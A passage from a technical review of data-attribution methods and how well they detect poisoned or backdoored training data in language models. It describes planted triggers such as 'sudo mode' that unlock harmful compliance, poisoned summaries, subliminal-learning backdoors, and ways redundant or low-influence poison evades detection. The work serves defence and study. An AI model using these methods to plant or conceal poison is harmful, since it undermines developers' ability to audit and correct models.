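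Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. They assumed that most of this text was in the model's training data, which Meta has not released. The index took up 3.5 terabytes. At the speed they measured, building it would take about 59 hours on one A100 graphics card. Scoring 256 queries would then take less than two hours. They estimated that the same job would take 11,300 A100 hours with EK-FAC, because it recomputed every training gradient for each batch of four queries.

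The advantage is much smaller for a single investigation. With only four queries, EK-FAC would need about 177 hours, three times as long as building LoGra's index. Compressing the queries as Grosse and colleagues did should also narrow the gap for larger batches. A new version of the model needs a new index, so an index is most worthwhile for a developer who expects to run many queries on the same model over time.

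*LoRIF* compresses LoGra's tables further. It approximates each table by one column multiplied by one row, which reduces 1,024 numbers to 64, the figure used in the storage example. It also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, because the full matrix grows with the square of the table size and can exceed a graphics card's memory.

The column and row leave out much of the tables' detail. In GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, they captured only 30% to 38% of the tables' squared size. With the other settings unchanged, this step reduced storage from 2,298 to 16.6 gibibytes (GiB) and lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207. *LoRIF* recovers some of the accuracy by starting from larger tables or keeping more columns and rows.

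TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), adds a step that scales each compressed gradient to length one after correcting it for the optimiser and the curvature, so the score is a cosine similarity. Without this step, a few documents with very large gradients can rank highly for many unrelated queries. Choe and colleagues had the same problem with outliers and divided LoGra's scores by a measure of self-influence.

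Like GAS, TrackStar does not account for how far each document moved the weights. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, this omission favoured very short texts. The table shows results from *LoRIF* for GPT2-small, with 232,585 training sequences and 487 queries.

| Method | LDS | Stored gradients | Time to score the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | None | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
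| LoGra, large index | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar, large index | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoGra, medium index | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient similarity, large index | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

Compression lowers accuracy, and dropping the curvature lowers it far more. The most accurate version of LoRIF took about 6 hours to prepare, while LoGra's large index took 37 minutes.

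TrackStar's lower score may matter less when looking for poisoned examples, since ignoring gradient length helped GAS find well-learned examples. The comparison also doesn't test TrackStar on tracing facts, its main purpose.

### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids the inverse Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the model. Starting from the trained weights, each step follows the gradient of a random batch, pulls the weights back towards their trained values and adds random noise. At each sampled set of weights w, the method records the loss on every training example and every query. The score is their covariance:

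score(z, q) = Cov(L(z; w), L(q; w))

A positive score means that z supports the output. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' detector of suspicious inputs relies on the same idea.

This method works with any type of layer and needs no fitting stage. It can also score every pair of tokens at once, which would help an investigator find the relevant phrase in a long document. In a test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest models. EK-FAC spends much of its running time fitting the curvature, which isn't worthwhile for so few sequences.

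The method scales poorly with the amount of data because each sample requires a forward pass over all the training examples under investigation. The speed test used 2,000 samples. Since a forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a training step, using that many samples on a whole corpus would take as much compute as about 670 training passes, compared with roughly one for EK-FAC and LoGra.

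On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian influence function matched EK-FAC's accuracy to within the margin of error but took about five times as long. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, it was less accurate than EK-FAC, apparently because sampling is harder for language models. Researchers also don't yet know how to choose some of its settings, such as the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. Slides on *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference give its limits as about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens. It is therefore better suited to examining a shortlist of documents than to searching a corpus.

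### Fine-tuning sets and pretraining corpora

Attribution over a fine-tuning set now takes a fairly modest amount of compute. *LoRIF* indexed 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B in 72 hours on one H200 graphics card, and 3.8 million for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model in about 200 hours on two. The Apertus index was 1,335 GiB, and scoring 1,000 queries took 14 minutes. To save time, *LoRIF* used only the first 512 tokens of each Apertus example, so it would miss poison later in the text. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 cards, using a simplified form of attribution that uses only the model's last few layers.

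Retraining models this large hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the evidence for attribution accuracy is weaker at this scale. *LoRIF* used a tail-patch test, which trains the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measures how much the probability of the query's output rises. For Apertus, the rise was 0.39% with LoRIF and 0.18% with LoGra. The test shows that training on these examples can make the output more likely, but not that the model would have failed to produce it without them.

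In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model, the largest in these 2026 tests, using four H200 cards and compressed curvature matrices. Their software also chooses the more efficient of two exact ways to represent each gradient. For a 512-token text and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, storing the separate vectors a and g takes a quarter of the space of the full gradient. Each timing run covered only 512 training sequences, so it shows that the calculation fits in memory, but not that searching the training data is practical.

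Liu and colleagues checked accuracy on smaller models, with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each one further on 512 short sequences, then replayed the training without each of 50 sequences in turn. On GPT-2, predictions from a method that follows the AdamW optimiser through training had a correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects. MAGIC reached 0.833 and took longer. These runs lasted only 16 steps, so they avoided the errors that build up over longer training.

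| Method | Largest model | Data scored in that run |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues (2023) | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens |
| LoGra (2024) | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens |
| TrackStar (2024) | 8 billion | 365 million documents, 160 billion tokens |
| LoRIF (2026) | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, at most 2 billion tokens |
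| EK-FAC, Liu and colleagues (2026) | 110 billion | 512 sequences, about 260,000 tokens |

TrackStar's run covered by far the most data, scoring every document in the model's pretraining corpus for each query without a word filter. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, the index for such a corpus takes up to 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per document. Uncompressed gradients at two bytes per number would have needed almost 6 exabytes, about 67,000 times as much. The 2026 runs used larger models but far less data, and *LoRIF* leaves testing on full pretraining corpora to future work.

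Modern corpora are also much larger than TrackStar's. Llama 3's has 15 trillion tokens, according to Choe and colleagues. At the speed and storage they measured for LoGra, indexing it would take about 890,000 A100 hours and 52 petabytes. At the prices they quote, the computing would cost about $3.5 million and storing the index for a year about $14 million.

Better compression would reduce the storage needed. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's column-and-row step used one-twentieth of the space LoGra did for tables of the same size, and the tail-patch score fell only from 0.55% to 0.50%. Computation is harder to reduce, because a developer must still compute each document's gradient before compressing it. The developer could compute gradients for fewer layers or fewer documents, but might then miss the poison.

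Anyone who uses attribution to clean a pretraining corpus should compare it with filters that need less compute. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that both methods should get the same total compute, including what is used for indexing, scoring and test runs. They propose using attribution to discover which kinds of text matter, then building a low-compute filter that needs no new gradients. For poisoning, this might mean tracing one attack in a small sample and searching the full corpus for documents with the same pattern. The search would not find an unrelated attack, and the sample would have to contain enough of the poison to reveal the pattern.

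## Does attribution find poisoned examples in language models?

A language model outputs a long string of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with an attack. Methods that traced a single misclassified photograph back to planted training images may therefore work less well on text. Early tests on large language models were discouraging, but later methods have done better, mostly by changing the query or by adding a separate check on what the training text contains.

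### The 2024 negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind Δ-Influence, concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on harmful requests paired with replies that complied if the request ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode" and refused if it had no trigger.

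Starting from a new request with a trigger, they ranked the training examples with three influence methods: plain gradient similarity, the stochastic recursion LiSSA, and DataInf, which saves computation by averaging the inverses of many small per-example matrices instead of inverting their average. They compared these with representation similarity, or RepSim, which needs no gradients. RepSim runs each example through the model and ranks the examples by how closely the final layer's values at the last token match those for the request.

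Each trigger appeared in about 300 training examples. The table shows what share of the 300 top-ranked examples had the same trigger as the query.

| Method | Llama 2: 1, 3 and 5 triggers | Mistral: 1, 3 and 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 73%, 21%, 25% | 73%, 28%, 19% |
| LiSSA | 73%, 24%, 25% | 73%, 28%, 19% |
| DataInf | 76%, 35%, 27% | 79%, 28%, 18% |
| RepSim | 100%, 99%, 91% | 98%, 95%, 89% |

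The published examples suggest that each dataset also contained an equal-sized group of requests with no trigger. If so, a random ranking would score 50% with one trigger, 25% with three and 17% with five. The influence methods were clearly useful with one trigger and close to random with several.

But adding triggers also changed the task. A method only had to separate poisoned examples from clean ones when there was one trigger, but with five it also had to tell "sudo mode" from "do anything now". A poisoned example with the wrong trigger counted as a miss, even though a developer cleaning a dataset would want to delete it too.

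RepSim's task was easier than its scores suggest. The triggers came at the end of the request, and RepSim uses the representation of the last token. If that token marks the end of the request, it comes right after the trigger. The training replies also opened differently for each trigger, with "Okey!" for "do anything now" and "Sure daddy!" for "I am your daddy". A representation that helps predict the next word should encode that difference. A text search for the trigger phrase would also have found every matching example, but the comparison did not include one. Triggers that vary in position or have no fixed wording would be a much harder test for RepSim.

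Another of their experiments removed the shared phrase. They mixed 20 harmful requests, each with a compliant reply, with 230 harmless instructions. Training on this mixture raised Llama 2's rate of compliance with other harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.48%. Given one of the resulting harmful replies, DataInf ranked a harmful training example first in 7.3% of cases, and the other two influence methods did so in less than 1%. Picking at random would succeed in 8% of cases. RepSim succeeded in 97.7% of cases on Llama 2 and 96.0% on Mistral.

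RepSim was much less reliable beyond its top-ranked example. Among its 20 top-ranked examples, 51.3% were harmful for Llama 2 and only 16.1% for Mistral. An investigator who checked those 20 for Mistral would have found about three of the 20 harmful examples.

### Why the influence methods failed

Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to damping. The Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has noticeable curvature in only a few directions, and damping gives all the others nearly the same multiplier. They argue that the inverse Hessian therefore has almost no effect and the score reduces to gradient similarity.

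This fits the near-identical results for LiSSA and gradient similarity, but the gradients may lie mostly in the few curved directions, as they did for clean images in the small network that Lyons Keenan and colleagues examined. In that case, the inverse Hessian would still change the scores a great deal. With damping of 0.1, it multiplies a gradient's component by 10 in a flat direction and by 0.91 in a direction with curvature 1. A simpler possible cause of LiSSA's result is that the experiment ran it for 10 iterations, while Wang and colleagues found that it can need thousands.

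Their more fundamental objection is that changes in weights are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data barely affected its compliance with harmful requests, while the harmful data raised it by about 91 percentage points. This comparison measures only how far the weights moved, though, and an influence score also depends on the direction.

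The influence methods' accuracy also varied erratically from one checkpoint to the next. The low-loss penalty may have contributed to this and to the poor rankings. Training on the mixed dataset could last 50 epochs, long enough for a model to memorise 20 replies, and none of the three methods corrected for gradient length as GAS does. The study is good evidence against these implementations at these settings, but it doesn't show whether a length-corrected score or a better Hessian estimate would have found the same examples.

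### Inverting the meaning of the query

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Jiawei Li, 2025) uses influence functions to compare each training example's effect on two versions of a test sentence, the original and one rewritten to mean the opposite. If a clean film review supports the answer "positive" for the original, it should oppose that answer for the rewritten version. A poisoned example that links a trigger to "positive" should support the answer both times, because the trigger is still there. The method therefore flags examples with a strong influence that stays the same, whereas Δ-Influence looks for influence that falls.

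The largest test used T5-small, a small language model, and 50,000 fine-tuning examples from ten tasks. In 1,000 of the examples, Jiawei Li replaced people's names with "James Bond" and changed the label to positive. The attack modestly raised the share of positive predictions across 32 test tasks, from 62.1% for a clean model to 64.4% for the poisoned one. On the five most affected tasks, the share rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

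The method inverted each query by putting "Sorry, NOT" in front of it and exclamation marks after it. It flagged 653 training examples, of which 23 were poisoned. Its precision was 3.5%, compared with 2% for picking at random, and its recall was 2.3%. Even this result depended on using the 100 test inputs with the most trigger words as queries, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

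A separate test on 1,000 film-review sentences, 33 of them poisoned, went much better. It used six alterations, including paraphrases and several kinds of negation. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most across the alterations found all 33, with a precision of 66%. Flagging only those that looked suspicious under several types of alteration gave a precision of 100% and a recall of 91%. The first method is hard to reconcile with the original idea that a poisoned example's influence should stay the same.

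Jiawei Li presents these figures as an improvement on the 3.5%, but that number came from a dataset 50 times as large. The ensemble may work at that size, but the paper shows it working on only 1,000 examples.

After the 50 examples flagged by the variance rule were removed and the model was fine-tuned again, its share of positive predictions returned to the clean model's level. The outcome was clearer in a test on school maths problems, where the attacker's examples, 1% of the data, taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model to answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten top-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. Removing those 100 and retraining eliminated the phrase from the model's outputs without changing its accuracy on the maths.

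The dataset, GSM8K, has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 of the 75 poisoned examples were still in it. Surprisingly, they no longer had any effect, even though they all paired the same name with the same answer. Retraining after removing 100 random problems would help show whether the attack was simply unstable.

The method has not yet worked on a larger general-purpose chat model. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, there was not enough memory for the six alterations. A simple cut-off on the influence scores found all the poisoned examples, which made up 5% of the data, but its precision was 5.9%, which implies that it flagged about 85% of the training set.

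### Contrasting toxic with harmless text

Harmful behaviour can also come from text that nobody planted. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) looks for the sources of the toxic language that models learn from ordinary web pages during pretraining.

They began with the standard approach. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each training example by its average influence on a set of toxic completions. Then they deleted the top-ranked examples and trained again from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by 33% but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

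One problem is that high-scoring documents are full of common words and punctuation, which help the model to produce any text, toxic or not. IF-Guide subtracts this shared part and scores each token separately:

score(token) = (g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token)

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average loss gradients for toxic and harmless completions. A positive score means the token supports toxic completions more than harmless ones. If the word "the" scores 5 for both kinds, its final score is 0, while an insult that scores 3 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text gets a final score of 3. Sindlinger and colleagues' contrast between right and wrong answers is similar. Scoring tokens separately also keeps one abusive sentence from being lost in a long document's total score.

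IF-Guide treats the top 1% of tokens as suspicious. It ranks documents by how many suspicious tokens they contain and how high those tokens score, then works down the list, taking each suspicious token and its immediate neighbours until it has 2% of the corpus. It leaves these tokens in the data but reverses their effect on training:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

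With λ = 1, training raises the probability of ordinary tokens as usual and lowers the probability of the selected ones.

The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than models trained normally, and up to three times less toxic than models treated with existing methods such as DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Scoring can also use a smaller model than the one being trained. Scoring a billion tokens on one H100 graphics card took 145 hours with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M at lower numerical precision.

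The penalty teaches the model to avoid the selected words, which deletion can't do, so some of the improvement probably comes from the penalty itself. These results therefore don't show that attribution found the text responsible for the toxicity. The first experiment, where deletion achieved little, is more relevant to a developer who plans to delete the flagged data.

### Starting from known unsafe examples

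Long outputs cause a similar problem in fine-tuning data. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that using a long harmful reply as the query gave poor rankings, because ordinary words outnumbered the harmful ones. For such cases, the paper's method, DABUF, builds the query from training examples instead. A moderation classifier, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, picks fewer than 200 suspicious examples from the training set, and people check them. The confirmed examples become the query, and DABUF ranks the rest of the data by the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and the query's.

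DABUF therefore extends a partial list of bad examples. It depends on the classifier to find the first few, so it could miss an attack whose examples all look harmless.

Pan and colleagues added unsafe exchanges to 41,573 harmless ones. One test used 97 exchanges from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and another used 65 from XSTest-Response, a set of more explicit harmful replies. The unsafe exchanges made up about 0.2% of the data in each test. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. They also removed the 100 top-ranked examples, retrained Llama-3-8B and tested it on 30 new harmful prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response.

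| Method | Detection, ToxicChat | Detection, XSTest | Harmful replies, ToxicChat | Harmful replies, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | | | 28 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| DABUF | 0.52 | 0.74 | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.45 | 0.86 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.30 | 0.83 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| GradSafe (gradients, without the training run) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 28 of 30 | 5 of 20 |

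On XSTest-Response, WildGuard found more of the unsafe examples, but removing DABUF's selection left fewer harmful replies. One would hope for this from attribution, but the difference was only two prompts. With Gemma-2-9B, removing DABUF's selection also left fewer harmful replies than removing WildGuard's on both ToxicChat (20 versus 24) and XSTest-Response (3 versus 4). These results consistently favor DABUF, but the test sets are too small to tell how large its advantage is.

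DABUF can use the model's outputs directly as the query when they are short. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 biographies labelled with occupations and used the model's biased answers as the query. DABUF's 100 top-ranked examples included 61 biased ones for Llama and 67 for Gemma, compared with 50 for a general-purpose text-embedding model that compares meanings.

Bias was measured as the gap between how often a model recognised male and female physicians. Removing the 100 top-ranked examples reduced Gemma's gap from 0.08 to 0.02, the same as training without any of the biased examples. Llama's gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 when trained without the biased examples. The 89 biased examples still in Llama's training data were apparently enough to sustain most of the effect.

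### Poisoned summaries

The attacks in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) need no trigger. The attacker alters summaries in a fine-tuning set so that the model learns to reverse the tone of an article, add toxic language, change a fact or describe social groups unfairly. The model then misbehaves on ordinary articles, so the developer can observe the problem without first finding a special input.

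The defence fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then uses DataInf to average each training example's influence over 1,000 clean articles. It checks the content of the 20% of examples whose scores are largest in magnitude. For example, it uses a sentiment classifier to find summaries whose tone contradicts the article, and another model to find factual contradictions. Any example that fails a check goes on the list for removal.

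Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models with up to 13 billion parameters on six datasets. With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack, so about 36% to 43% of the examples in that fifth were poisoned. The content checks then raised precision to between 86% and 96%.

The reported recall of 84% to 94% must refer only to the poison within the top fifth, because recall for the tone-reversal attack on the BART-Large model is 93% even though only 86% of the poison reached the content checks. Recall over the whole dataset would be about 80% (0.86 × 0.93) for that attack, and about 60% for the hardest combination of model and attack.

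The poisoned examples may also have high influence partly because they were chosen for it. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024), used influence scores to choose which examples to poison, and the new work adopts two of its attacks. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison evenly over examples of high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. An attacker who chooses examples at random, or avoids influential ones, might be harder to catch than the main results suggest.

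It is also unclear how much the influence scores contribute. The five comparison methods include TracIn and full retraining, but none of them runs the content checks on every example in the dataset. A sentiment classifier needs little computation to check 30,000 summaries. If it found the reversed summaries with few false alarms, a developer could skip the attribution step for that attack.

The defence repairs the model by raising the model's loss on the flagged examples. This removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases and barely affected the quality of ordinary summaries. High precision probably explains why this repair did less damage than SCRUB, a similar method, did to image classifiers. Full retraining without the poison removed the behaviour completely and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for the repair, so there was little reason to avoid retraining at this scale.

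### Deleting or rewriting the top-ranked examples

A comparison with random deletion shows whether a ranking has found examples that matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, made that comparison on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied when a model declines to answer, first for questions with no known answer and then for harmful requests, and they added no poisoned examples.

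For each model, the researchers used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples and selected 1,600 from each end of the ranking. They then retrained the model after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or replacing only their responses. They kept the data in the same order throughout and used random sets of 1,600 examples as controls.

On questions without a known answer, deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects that did not reliably exceed those of the random controls. The model's behaviour sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Using half or twice as many examples did not fix this.

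Results on harmful requests were similar. The table shows how often OLMo2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, safely handled requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. The selected examples are those whose scores predict that they support refusal. Without any change, the model handled 84.1% of the requests safely.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
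|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double their weight | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Replace responses with refusals | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Replace responses with agreement | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Deleting random examples weakened refusal slightly more than deleting those selected by influence as supporting refusal. Replacing the examples' responses with agreement had a far larger effect, especially for the influence-selected examples. On another set of harmful prompts, though, the difference was small, with 33.4% of responses safe after rewriting the influence-selected examples and 34.6% after rewriting random ones.

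Rewriting had clearer effects on unanswerable questions. OLMo2-7B originally declined 46.9% of them. After Luo and colleagues replaced the responses in the 1,600 lowest-ranked examples with statements that the model could not answer the question, it declined 63.3%. The same change to random examples raised the rate to only 50.2%.

They also compared EK-FAC with simpler ways of choosing which examples to rewrite in the 1-billion-parameter model's training data, including training loss, gradient similarity, TRAK and a probe that uses the model's hidden representations to detect unanswerable questions. Rewriting the examples chosen by EK-FAC had the largest lasting effects. The probe did well when the new responses taught the model to answer, but much worse when they taught it to decline, perhaps because many of the examples it picked already had responses that declined. This differs from RepSim's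 clear win in the 2024 tests, but those tests measured how well methods found examples with a matching trigger, while this experiment measured how much rewriting the chosen examples changed the model.

A ranking can evidently identify examples that are useful to change without identifying the ones that caused the original behaviour. Rewriting a response gives the model something new to learn, so its success doesn't show that the old response mattered. The first two rows of the table are the relevant ones for a developer who hopes to remove a fault by deleting examples.

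They may still be too pessimistic about planted attacks. A model can learn to refuse from thousands of ordinary examples, so the remaining ones can make up for the 1,600 that were deleted, but it learns to obey "sudo mode" only from the attacker's examples. Rewriting examples might also help repair a poisoned model. A developer could keep a poisoned prompt, including its trigger, and replace the harmful reply with a refusal, which would train the model against the backdoor. Luo and colleagues did not test this, and their refusal training also made the model reject more harmless requests.

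### How the tests differ

| Study | Source of the behaviour | Training stage | Simple comparison | Retraining after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2024) | Up to five planted triggers, or harmful replies | Fine-tuning | Representation similarity, but no text search | Not for the poisoned data |
| Jiawei Li (2025) | One planted trigger, in 1% to 5% of examples | Fine-tuning | Highest training loss | Yes, without a random control |
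| Coalson and colleagues (2025) | Toxic language already in web text | Mainly pretraining on a billion tokens | Word lists and other filters | Yes, with little effect |
| Pan and colleagues (2025) | Added unsafe or biased examples, 0.2% to 1.5% | Fine-tuning | Moderation classifiers or text embeddings | Yes, with 20 or 30 test prompts for unsafe replies |
| Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) | Altered summaries without a trigger, usually 5% to 20% | Fine-tuning | No test of the content checks alone | Yes, as a benchmark for the repair |
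| Luo and colleagues (2026) | Ordinary examples, none planted | Fine-tuning | Random choice, training loss and a probe | Yes, with random controls |

The planted triggers were all fixed phrases, so a developer who has one triggered prompt can search the training data for its phrases and read the matches. Attribution would be more valuable for attacks that a text search can't find, such as the ordinary-looking programmer's notes that Hu and colleagues planted, but none of these six studies included such an attack.

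The poison was also far more common than it might be in a real pretraining corpus. Even the 0.2% in DABUF's test is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. DABUF's precision would probably be far lower at the smaller share.

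## What happens when the harm comes from many examples together?

If an attacker plants many similar examples, the group can control the model's behaviour even though each example has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, because the remaining examples still produce that behaviour when one is removed. Some other poisoned examples have no effect until the developer mixes them with harmless data.

### Redundant poison

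Suppose an attacker plants 100 poisoned examples, and the backdoor works if at least 50 of them remain in the training data. Let the output be 1 if the backdoor works and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting any one of the poisoned examples leaves 99, so the output stays at 1 and the leave-one-out effect is zero. Leave-one-out effects therefore can't distinguish the poisoned examples from clean data.

| Poisoned examples in the training data | Output | Change after deleting one more |
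|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | −1 |
| 49 | 0 | 0 |

An investigator would have to delete 51 poisoned examples to stop the attack, and the first 50 deletions would seem to achieve nothing. After those 50, each remaining poisoned example would have the largest possible leave-one-out effect, although its content hasn't changed.

Datamodels can detect these examples because they compare models trained on random subsets. If each example has a 50% chance of being in a subset, one poisoned example changes the outcome only when the subset contains exactly 49 of the other 99. The probability of that is

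C(99, 49) / 2⁹⁹ ≈ 0.08

where C(99, 49) is the number of ways to choose 49 examples from 99. The backdoor therefore works about 8 percentage points more often in models trained with the example than in models trained without it, and a linear regression without a penalty gives the example a weight of about 0.08. A clean example gets a weight of about zero. With 2,500 training runs, the random error in a simple comparison of the two sets of models is about 0.02, so an effect of 0.08 would stand out clearly from a typical clean example.

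The subsets must be the right size, though. If each example had a 90% chance of inclusion, nearly every subset would contain about 90 poisoned examples, and adding or removing one would almost never change the outcome, so the weights would again be practically zero. Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this problem when random halves of their data contained too many poisoned examples to reveal the trigger.

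Even with suitable subsets, the datamodel's weights don't add up to the effect of the group. The 100 weights sum to about 8, but deleting all 100 examples can lower the output by only 1. Leave-one-out effects sum to 0. The weights are still useful for ranking the examples.

Real backdoors rarely start working at one exact number of poisoned examples, but some have a rough threshold. For Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, it was between 100 and 250 documents. Similarly, the Witches' Brew attack failed after a flagged set containing only part of its poison was removed.

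### Adding up individual scores

Influence functions usually estimate the effect of deleting a group by adding up its members' scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared these sums with the actual effects for many kinds of groups in real datasets. The sums correlated well with the actual effects, even when the errors were large, so they may be good enough for deciding which group to investigate first. But the paper also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold in every setting.

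Adding up individual scores leaves out two effects of deleting a group. The remaining examples make up a larger share of the training loss, and the curvature of the loss changes because the deleted examples no longer contribute to it. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) corrects for both. Basu and Feizi had also found, with other researchers, that influence functions are fragile on deep networks.

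Let p be the group's share of the n training examples. The first-order prediction for the shift in the weights after deleting group U is

Δ₁ = (1/(1 − p)) (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ_{z∈U} ∇L(z; θ̂)

The factor 1/(1 − p) accounts for the greater weight each remaining example has after the others are removed. In the earlier example with the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the summed scores for two of the zeros predicted a shift of 0.8 in the fit, but the true shift was 1.33. Here p is 0.4, so the corrected prediction is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which matches the true shift.

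The second-order term for a deletion is

Δ₂ = (p/(1 − p)) (H⁻¹H_U − I) Δ₁

where H_U is the average Hessian of the examples in the group. It is zero for the five numbers because every data point has the same curvature. If the group contributes more than its share of the curvature in the direction of the shift, deleting it moves the weights further than Δ₁ predicts, because the deleted examples were helping to hold the weights in place. The formula assumes that the loss has small third derivatives, meaning that its curvature changes slowly as the weights move.

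On MNIST, with a logistic regression and half of the training data removed, the second-order version improved the correlation between estimated and actual effects by more than 55%. It also helped select the most influential group for a given prediction. But Basu and colleagues found that on deep networks, neither version gave good estimates across different groups.

Backdoors are a difficult case even in a very simple model. In the earlier sticker example, k poisoned pictures pull a single sticker weight towards 1, and a penalty pulls it towards 0. Deleting all k poisoned pictures returns the weight to 0. The table compares this drop in the weight with the predictions.

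| Stickered pictures | Sum of individual predictions | With a second-order term | True fall in the sticker weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.158 | 0.909 |
| 150 | 0.0066 | 0.013 | 0.993 |

As the attack grows, the true effect of removing it increases, but the predicted effect shrinks. With 150 pictures in the attack, the summed scores underestimate the true effect by a factor of about 150. Adding the second-order term roughly doubles the prediction, but it remains far too small.

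Adding up influence scores can produce a large error even for a group that makes up a tiny share of the training data. Basu and colleagues note that the second-order coefficient grows with the square of the group's share, which suggests it should be negligible for 250 documents in a million. But if those documents are the only ones containing the trigger, they may supply almost all the curvature in the direction the backdoor uses. Adding up scores is safer when plenty of other data constrains the same weights, as with a random sample of ordinary photographs.

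### Poison that needs clean data

When poisoned examples are redundant, removing any one of them has little effect because the others can still cause the harm. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied a different case, in which poisoned examples had little effect even as a group but produced a backdoor when combined with clean examples.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the outputs don't display it. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

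This student never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

More training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all or none were poisoned.

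The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to zero. Removing the names from the prompts also reduced it to zero, because nothing then distinguished a poisoned prompt from a clean one.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier, where no teacher was involved. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". The fine-tuning data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch then made the network classify only 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that share to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it fell to 6.2%.

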